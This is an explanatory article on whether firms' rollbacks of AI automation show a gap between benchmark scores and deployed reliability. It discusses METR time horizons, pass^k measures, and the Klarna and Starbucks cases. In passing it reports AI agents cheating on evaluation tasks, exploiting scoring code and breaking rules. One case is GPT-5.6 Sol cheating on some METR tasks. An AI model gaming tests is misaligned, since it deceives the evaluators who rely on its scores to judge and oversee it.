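# Automation rollbacks as evidence about the gap between benchmark scores and deployed AI performance

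## What a benchmark score, a deployed system and an automation rollback are

An automation rollback is a firm's public step back from using AI in place of human work. The firm may withdraw the system, bring back staff, or add a human check that it had expected the automation to remove. Since 2023, firms in customer service, legal work, news and software have taken such steps, while AI systems' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, have risen steeply. People who forecast AI capabilities rely heavily on those scores, and rollbacks appear to be evidence that the scores are misleading. The strength of that evidence depends on what a score measures, what changes when a firm deploys a system, and what exactly the firm took back.

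Two events in May 2026 show how easily a reader can compare a test result with a business decision when the two have little in common. On 8 May METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warned on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its software tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours of human work. The best models had begun to exceed what the tasks could measure. Ten days later, the Miami Herald reported, Starbucks told its coffee shops to go back to counting milk by hand. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the chain had announced an AI counting app the previous September and dropped it after nine months. The two events do not contradict each other, because one concerns AI writing software and the other concerns AI finding bottles on shelves.

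### Benchmarks, trends and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that marks the attempt. The benchmark score is the share of tasks a system gets right. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, and their graders should check the end state. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

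SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark made up of real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Anthropic reports that scores on the benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year.

Strictly, a benchmark score holds only for the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on those questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, and a firm's work may not resemble them.

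Graders also make mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes scores that overstate ability because an agent found the answers or exploited the scoring code, and scores that understate it because the agent lacked a tool or met a rigid marking rule. Anthropic gives an example of an understated score. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, though an airline might not want that result.

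A benchmark trend is the line that successive models' scores trace over time. To extend one, a forecaster plots the best scores against release dates, fits a curve and continues it. Percentages are awkward for this because they stop at 100 and because benchmarks stop being useful. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress. Eighteen months later, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI dropped it, citing flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data, and recommended a successor. A long trend in percentage scores therefore usually combines results from several benchmarks.

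The time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring in human time. It is the length of task, counted by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first times human experts on each task, then runs the AI agent on the same tasks several times over. It next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

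Here b sets how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, which gives the shorter time e^((a − ln 4)/b). A model therefore has a different horizon at each success threshold. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. It also doesn't mean that a firm can hand over every shorter task.

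METR fits an exponential to successive horizons, which assumes a constant doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that time at about seven months and, by extending the trend, projects that AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a month within five years. The projection depends heavily on the doubling time. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon about a thousandfold, take just under six years at seven months each but only three and a third years at four months each.

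That forecast depends on two conditions. The first is that the trend continues, and there is some doubt about what a straight line on the chart means. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the original paper's main authors adds that in one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumed shape of future growth can move the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The second condition is that performance on the test tasks carries over to real ones. Kwa and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and it is the one that rollbacks might bear on.

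### From the test to the job

Deployed performance is how well a system does the real job, given the mix of cases that come up and the costs of errors and checking. Five things change between the test and the job.

The first difference is the mix of cases, which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, measures directly. Agents develop their solutions against cases they can see, and the grader then scores the work on hidden ones. For the three strongest models scored both ways, the visible cases would have given a score of 64, while the hidden cases gave 48. When the visible and hidden cases were drawn in the same way, the two scores were often within about three points of each other. But on two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions, the agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. A firm's customers, documents and storerooms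 are similarly new to the system it deploys, and the firm seldom has a hidden set of cases that would reveal such a gap in advance.

Requests also become less clear in deployment. Anthropic advises test writers to keep only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it cites an audit of another benchmark in which agents could fail because the task never named the file path that the grader assumed. This is sound advice for a test, where ambiguity adds noise, but it removes the ambiguity that customers and managers put into almost every request. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with no background could do in two hours, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the same limit in all sandboxed tests, which can approximate open-ended settings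 but cannot fully reproduce them.

Most benchmarks deduct the same mark for every failure, but failures in deployment differ in their consequences. At Starbucks, an overcount meant that a store running low on a product did not receive enough of it. Failures in medicine can be more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, cites a study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. According to the METR note, tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

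In a test, the grader checks the output, but in a firm somebody has to spend time finding out whether it is right. This checking time does not necessarily shrink as models improve. The METR note warns that a model with double the time horizon may need half as many human interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded holistically instead of algorithmically.

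The last change is duration. Unlike a test run, which ends, a deployed system has to keep working as products, prices and procedures change around it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for the error of treating short-term performance as durable capability. A shift supervisor whom Rogelberg interviewed said the Starbucks app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". That is one employee's impression, but no pre-launch test would have detected a later decline.

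Some of these changes can help the system. In deployment, staff can get it past a blocked web page or a missing permission that would have made it fail a test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends such help because the paper is about the upper bound of what an agent can do with enough resources and some assistance. A firm's results depend on average performance, so a forecaster interested in the upper bound and a manager interested in the average can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model in the same month.

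### Kinds of rollback

Rollbacks differ in how much of the automation the firm reverses. Starbucks dropped its app and returned to the old method, a case of *system withdrawn*. Ford is a case of *staff restored beside a system that stays*. It said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*), and it still counts AI among the sources of its quality gains. The payments firm Klarna is another such case, although it disputes the word "reversal", according to Forkast.

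A *planned job cut cancelled* is the reversal of a staffing decision. Quartz (2026) reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a cut of more than 40 customer service jobs after the voice bot meant to replace them produced more calls instead of fewer. *Human sign-off added* means that the system keeps producing work but a person must now approve it, as when a law firm lets AI draft a filing and then requires a lawyer to confirm every citation. A *pilot never extended* is the least visible kind, because the firm lets the trial end without expanding it and may not announce the decision.

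Some cases are hard to classify. Quartz groups IBM with the Australian bank because IBM's AI handled about 94% of human-resources requests and the company later announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States. Forkast describes the same hiring as a redesign, not a correction. IBM did not withdraw the system, and the new hires are spread across all its business units, so on this evidence its case is not a rollback.

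Withdrawal and added sign-off are the most direct evidence about a system's ability, provided that errors prompted them. A firm that withdraws a system because it keeps making mistakes has compared its output with the alternative and found it worse. A firm that adds sign-off has found the output useful but not reliable enough to go unchecked. Restored staff are evidence about the part of the work that people took back, which is often the harder part. A planned job cut depends on a firm's estimate of how many people it will need, and the firm may cancel the cut for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as poor planning or union pressure. An abandoned pilot is the weakest evidence of the five, because an outsider could not tell whether it ended over poor performance, a budget cut or its sponsor's departure.

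### Questions to ask of a case

Six questions bring out how much a given rollback can carry.

1. What did the firm promise? A system can perform exactly as its test scores suggested and still disappoint a firm that expected it to replace a whole department.
2. Which model generation did it use? This means the release period of the underlying model, which is often one or more generations behind the best available by the time the rollback makes the news.
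3. What failure did anyone measure, and who measured it? An error rate from an audit is worth more than a complaint, and a complaint from a daily user is worth more than a chief executive's remark about quality.
4. What did the firm reverse: the system, the staffing, or only the plan?
5. What stayed automated? If most of the work did, the rollback concerns the remainder.
6. What happened afterwards? The firm may have returned with a newer model, or results may have improved for some unrelated reason.

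The Starbucks rollback is fairly well reported, but some details are missing. The company's app was meant to count milk, syrups and similar stock automatically and flag shortages. Rogelberg names the vendor, NomadGo, but no underlying model. Employees told Reuters that the app miscounted and mislabelled items and missed bottles on the shelf, but nobody has published an error rate, and Starbucks said it made the change to standardise counting across its shops. It returned to counting by hand but kept other AI tools, including an assistant that gives baristas recipes and a program that sequences orders. Its reported 7.1% growth in comparable US sales was for a quarter that ended before it dropped the app, so the figure cannot show whether counting by hand worked better. All this is decent evidence that the app did not suit Starbucks's storerooms, but it has almost no bearing on the models on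 METR's chart, whose horizons, according to the METR note, are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software.

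## Why a high average score can still mean unreliable service

Even a benchmark that closely resembles a firm's work can mislead the firm, because an average score does not show how failures are spread across that work. A manager also needs to know this to decide which cases to hand over to the system and which a person must still check, and those decisions can be opposite for two systems with the same score.

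### Two agents that both score 90%

When a system attempts the same task several times, two measures describe how its failures fall. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is exactly 0 or 1. A benchmark reports the average of either measure over all its tasks. Pass@k became well known through tests of code-writing models. Pass^k comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests.

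Suppose a firm receives ten types of request in equal numbers and tests two agents on them. The erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every type. The patchy agent always succeeds on nine types and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

The firm can give the patchy agent the nine types of request it always gets right and send the tenth to staff, and nobody then needs to check the agent's work. The erratic agent will still fail one in ten of its remaining requests whichever types the firm takes away, so the firm must either check every answer or accept the failures.

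When answers are easy to check, the erratic agent is better than the patchy one. A programmer whose tests catch every bad solution can rerun the erratic agent after a failure, and it will solve 99% of tasks within two attempts, while the patchy agent will never solve the tenth type. Pass@k therefore suits a forecaster who wants an upper bound, and pass^k suits a firm whose customers each get one answer and act on it.

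A safe scope also depends on the firm recognising requests of the tenth type before the agent acts on them. If the failures share no feature that staff or software can spot in advance, the patchy agent is about as hard to deploy as the erratic one, even though its pass^8 is twice as high.

Failures also compound within a single job. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on time horizons, gives the example of a system that gets each step right 95% of the time and so finishes a twenty-step job only 36% of the time.

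### Where real agents fall between the two

Running each task once cannot show whether an agent is unreliable on every task or reliably solves some and fails others. If an agent with a 50% average score solves each task either always or never, two runs will both succeed on 50% of the tasks. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, both runs will succeed on about 25%. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) works out how much repeated runs can add to time-horizon data, where the curve from single runs fits both possibilities equally well.

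METR usually runs each task six times, and agents' results fall somewhere between fully consistent and purely random. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian found that across METR's whole data set, an agent's runs at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% under a model in which the runs are independent and the chance of success depends only on the task's length.

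Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, it would need an 84% success rate on each attempt to have an even chance of four straight successes. The drop would then be much larger, because Metavert's figures put the 80% horizon for recent models at four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. The smaller drop is further evidence that agents' failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

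Models differ a good deal in how consistently they succeed or fail on the same task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a quick diagnostic that compares an agent's measured pass^k, the rate at which it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, with its average success rate raised to the power k. The two numbers agree for a purely erratic agent. The paper treats any gap as a sign that the runs share something, such as the difficulty of the task.

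*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business-workflow tasks and reports pass^20, the share of tasks a model completes on all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts. If it had the same 58% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%. Its actual pass^20 was 47%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it almost never fails. Kimi-K3 looks much more erratic. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the best result of any model, but its pass^20 was only 18%.

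GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, which measures how often a model succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on pass^20, at 48%. A firm choosing by single-attempt score would have preferred four models to GPT-6 Astra, and at least three of them were less dependable.

### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that have long had to certify their systems. It divides reliability into four dimensions.

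| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope when the wording, data formats or tools change? | Five paraphrases of each instruction, altered formats, tool faults injected with 20% probability |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
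| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how serious are its breaches? | A language model judges each run against a list of constraints |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web and work with files. The team used 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of tau-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

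To measure consistency of outcomes, they compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate over the five runs, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. The patchy agent would score 1. The erratic agent's true value is 0.64, but with only five runs the formula would give about 0.71 on average, because five successes in a row often happen by luck.

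Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. The newest models also broke the rules far less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach. Consistency of outcomes stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped with faulty tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. That weakness is more worrying for customer service because every customer words a request differently.

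For a firm that wants a safe scope, the most important finding may be a less prominent one about discrimination, the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench, but it did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse for some of the most recent models. With good discrimination, even an erratic agent can have a safe scope, because the firm can send its low-confidence cases to staff. Good calibration alone does not allow this. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the firm decide which cases to escalate.

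The flat trend in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues report is compatible with a steep fall in the number of failures. Consistent failure gets the maximum score under their formula, so a task that an agent never solves scores 1, and the score drops to 0 once the agent learns to solve it half of the time. A model that starts to solve harder tasks some of the time can therefore lose consistency without serving any user worse than before. The formula works this way because they wanted a measure of reliability that did not simply repeat accuracy.

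The evidence is also narrow, covering two benchmarks, one agent set-up for each, and only 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers used the least random setting for models that allow it, so the results may overstate the reliability a firm would get. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are at least a generation behind those now on sale.

### Easy questions, sixteen right answers

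Google researchers tested newer models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). The test uses questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

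Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. Pass^4 is the chance that four answers drawn at random from those six are all right. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid it, so pass^4 is one third. The family score multiplies pass^4 across the family's four prompts, so it is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. One wrong answer among the 24 that a model gave for a family cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

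The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on single attempts became large ones on the 16-answer measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on single attempts.

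On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time and half from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes. In the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, very little of the shortfall came from inconsistent answers. It answered 97.9% of individual prompts correctly at least once in four tries (pass@4) and 97.5% correctly all four times (pass^4), so it nearly always got a prompt either right every time or wrong every time. If its errors had been random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time.

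It is hard to see where an agent like that will fail, which makes it harder to scope than it should be. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families of four near-identical prompts with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. Human judgement of difficulty does not help much either. Across 19 categories of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models struggled to count objects and read text in images, and visual perception errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. A manager who gave the model the easy-looking questions and kept the hard-looking ones for staff would get the division roughly backwards.

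Reliability also depends on the setting at which a firm runs a model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7% of single attempts right at maximum reasoning effort and 79.3% at low effort, a drop of about 12 points. On the 16-answer measure, its score fell about 32 points, from 67.6% to 35.3%. A firm that chooses a cheaper setting than the one behind a published score may lose far more reliability than accuracy.

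The 85.8% comes from a test made up of known weak spots, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. Everyday requests would give higher scores. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the questions were not aimed at those models in particular. But models share weak spots. For example, in one prompt family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble.

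The other caveat is that the test does not establish that the best models are less reliable than people at these questions, because nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right. Four people answered each original question once, without a calculator or other tools, and individually got 90.8% right. That figure is slightly inflated, since the researchers had already dropped any question that fewer than three of the four answered correctly. Each of the 12 best models beat it on single attempts. The test gives stronger evidence that the models' errors often fall where a supervisor would not look for them.

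### The time horizon at higher thresholds

METR's time horizons show that the work a firm can delegate to AI shrinks quickly as the firm demands more reliability. In METR's data file, which Metavert read in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 5 to 61 hours and 27 to 170 minutes. The ranking of models also depends on the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon is shorter than Opus 4.6's at 50% success (6.4 hours) but longer at 80% (90 minutes).

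As of October 2026, the most recent model with usable horizons was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Its horizons are 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours. When METR later tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks. The result was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

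A reader can extend the fitted curve to stricter thresholds. In the logistic model from the previous section, with h for the 50% horizon and b for the slope, the horizon at success rate p is

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

Claude Opus 4.6's two published time horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds at given rates, imply a logistic slope of about 0.6. At 99% success, the odds of failure are 1/99, and raising that to the power of 1/slope gives about 0.00044. Multiplying by the 12-hour horizon for 50% success gives an estimated 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds.

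| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |

METR published the top two rows. The other three are extrapolated from its curve and are much less trustworthy. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and it is hard to time people well on those. The number of runs is also a problem. If an agent attempts 20 very short tasks six times each, a single failure lowers its success rate by almost one percentage point, which is the entire margin that a 99% threshold allows.

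Faulty tasks make this worse, because the fitted curve treats a failure caused by a broken grader the same as a real one. The logistic model predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted slope much flatter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) alters Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeds on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon then falls from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record is strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours. Applying the logistic formula to those two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, more than ten times the original estimate.

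A 99% horizon may not exist. In some of METR's alternative models, agents always fail a small share of tasks, however easy, as people do. If that share is above 1%, no task is short enough for 99% success. Claude Opus 4.6's 90% horizon of 18 minutes is also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so the true figure could easily be much shorter or longer.

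The gap between the published 50% and 80% horizons is partly an artefact of METR's model. METR found that most reasonable changes to the model shorten the 50% horizons of recent AI models and often lengthen the 80% ones. When the Claude Opus 4.6 figures came out, a commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon was close to the earlier trend line, while attention had gone to the jump at 50%. Another commenter suggested measurement noise as the reason. But none of METR's corrections closes the gap, and for the six most recent models the 80% horizon is still four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

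### Whether enough capability settles the matter

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, one on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks and the other unpredictably. They accept that reliability would stop being a separate problem at 100% accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they call this point practically vacuous, because current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

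The newer data support the objection more strongly than that reply implies. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the 18 models rank the same on single attempts as on 16 right answers, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places. Reliability also rose quickly between versions of the same model, from 49.7% on the 16-answer measure for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. On these simple questions, the more accurate model is nearly always the more reliable one. The business-workflow results, where GPT-6 Astra was fifth on one measure and second on the other, suggest that the link is weaker on longer jobs.

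METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how far reliability lags behind capability. Metavert reports that in METR's current fit, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6, the best models need about 3.4 more doublings, or about 14 months, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks they now complete 50% of the time. With Claude Mythos Preview's smaller gap, the lag would be 10 to 11 months. So far the lag has been a little shorter. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon passed that length about eight months later.

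The same calculation for 99% gives a lag of roughly two and a half to four years, depending on which of the fits above is used. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it assumes that the trend continues with the same slope and has all the weaknesses of the 99% horizon. Still, a lag of years is not a permanent barrier, so for any fixed job the objection is probably right eventually.

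As models improve, however, firms give them longer and harder work, and at the edge of what a model can do, its success rate is closer to 50% than to 99%. A firm that automates a process as soon as a benchmark suggests that a model can manage it is deploying the model before it is reliable. The harm depends on how serious a failure is and whether anyone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions. They also note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant but still be unfit to work alone.

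## Customer service: when the hard minority of cases decides the outcome

Customer service was one of the first kinds of work in which firms let AI answer people without anyone reviewing the reply. It looks well suited to automation because many customers ask the same few questions and a firm can easily count how many contacts the system handles. But a password reset and a disputed debt each count as one contact, although the debt may take a person many times longer. Several of the best-known rollbacks come from this sector, and in the most famous one the firm had announced that its system handled a very high number of contacts.

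### Klarna's two thirds

On 27 February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, published the first month's results of a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) and OpenAI's *Klarna* both report that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the firm's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, rated the assistant as highly as human agents, and made repeat inquiries 25% less often. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

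Klarna did not publish an error rate with these figures or in its later results announcements. The fall in repeat inquiries is the closest substitute, since customers who get a useless answer will often ask again. But it misses customers who gave up and those who acted on a wrong answer.

Another weakness of the comparisons with human agents is that the assistant and the staff probably handled different kinds of chats. If the assistant took the easier two thirds, and people with easy problems tend to give better ratings, an equal rating means that it did somewhat worse than staff would have done on those chats. Part of the drop from 11 minutes to two would also come from easier questions rather than faster software.

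Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tried Klarna's assistant at the time and called it "underwhelming", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). It recited Klarna's help pages and quickly passed him to a person, and he praised it for not making things up. This was one person's trial, but it suggests a system that kept errors low by escalating often.

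In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He said that customers must always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that the firm was testing an "Uber type of setup" with two freelance agents, who could work remotely from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. A spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for its outsourced service operation.

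The assistant's share of the work did not fall, although news coverage treated this as a firm giving up on AI. The trade publication CX Dive reported in the same month that the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries. Klarna also cited an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% fall in repeat issues since the launch. These figures appear to repeat the February 2024 results, since a drop from 11 minutes to two is a cut of 82%. If so, Klarna had offered no new evidence of quality in 15 months. The automated share had not visibly grown over that period either, even though the underlying models had improved a good deal. Klarna's spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, described the division of labour as "AI solves the easy stuff — our experts handle the moments that matter".

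Klarna has since credited the assistant with more work. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). In the same article, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped. Both accounts can be true if the complaints came from the minority of customers with complicated questions, because a small group has little effect on average satisfaction.

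CX Dive also reported that Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, despite the savings. Cost per customer is a fairer measure because the firm was growing quickly. The table below adds the most recent detailed figures, from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Active customers | Cost per customer | Share of revenue |
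|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $42m | about 86m | 49 cents | 5.9% |
| Q2 2025 | $51m | 111m | 46 cents | 6.2% |
| Q3 2025 | $50m | 114m | 44 cents | 5.5% |
| Q2 2026 | $58m | 120m | 48 cents | 5.6% |

The first row is calculated from the growth rates that Klarna reported a year later, and the last two columns are simple divisions. The cost of serving a customer was about the same in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Klarna's claim about savings could still be true, since the cost might have risen without the assistant, and the line covers operations as well as customer service. But the steady cost limits how much the assistant can have changed. From these accounts alone, an outsider would not guess that software was doing the work of more than 800 people, or that the firm had announced a change of course in May 2025.

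Headcount fell much more sharply, and commentators often cite this as proof that the automation worked. Klarna (2026) reports a 49% drop since the end of 2022. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports about 5,527 employees in 2022 and 2,907 in 2025, and attributes the fall to a hiring freeze and normal departures. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. About 20% of staff leave each year, so headcount would fall below 2,000 within two years if Klarna replaced nobody. His forecast therefore assumes that the firm will keep replacing many of the people who leave.

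This is weak evidence about customer service, because Klarna buys most of that work from contractors, whose staff do not appear in its headcount. Siemiatkowski said one aim of the freelance scheme was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna was still using in May 2025. That number is the most revealing in the case because it suggests how much work remained in the third of contacts that the assistant did not handle.

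### What one automated contact saves

Suppose a firm sends every contact to an AI system first. Let H be the cost of having a person handle a contact, A the cost of the AI, and r the share of contacts that the system escalates to a person. Let e be the extra error rate, meaning how many more contacts per hundred go wrong than if staff had handled them all, and L the average cost of an error. Then

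saving per contact = H − A − rH − eL

The firm avoids H, pays A every time, pays H again for the contacts that it escalates, and pays for the additional mistakes. Setting the saving to zero gives the break-even error rate, above which the automation loses money:

e = (H − A − rH) / L

In an invented example, a human contact costs $6, an AI contact costs $0.50 and the system escalates 30% of contacts to a human, so the saving before errors is 6 − 0.50 − 1.80 = $3.70 per contact. If an error costs $10, perhaps because the customer calls back and needs an apology and a small credit, the firm breaks even at an extra error rate of 37%, and almost any working system would save money. If an error costs $200, because the firm refunds the wrong person or loses a good customer, the break-even rate is 1.85%. The same software, with the same accuracy, could therefore save money at one firm and lose it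 at another.

The formula assumes that escalated contacts cost as much as the others, but in customer service they usually cost more. For example, the average is still $6 if 70% of contacts are simple and cost $3 while the other 30% are hard and cost $13. If the AI handles all the simple ones, human work on the hard ones still costs 0.3 × $13 = $3.90 per contact received, so the saving before errors falls from $3.70 to $1.60.

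| | Saving before errors | Break-even if an error costs $10 | Break-even if an error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts cost $6 | $3.70 | 37% | 1.85% |
| Simple ones cost $3, hard ones $13 | $1.60 | 16% | 0.8% |

In the second row, the firm can truthfully announce that AI handles 70% of its contacts, but the AI has removed only 35% of the human work. If the firm cuts 70% of its staff based on that figure, the people who remain will face more than twice as much work as they can do. Even if every answer the AI gives is correct, queues grow, customers with the most serious problems wait longest, and the firm starts hiring again.

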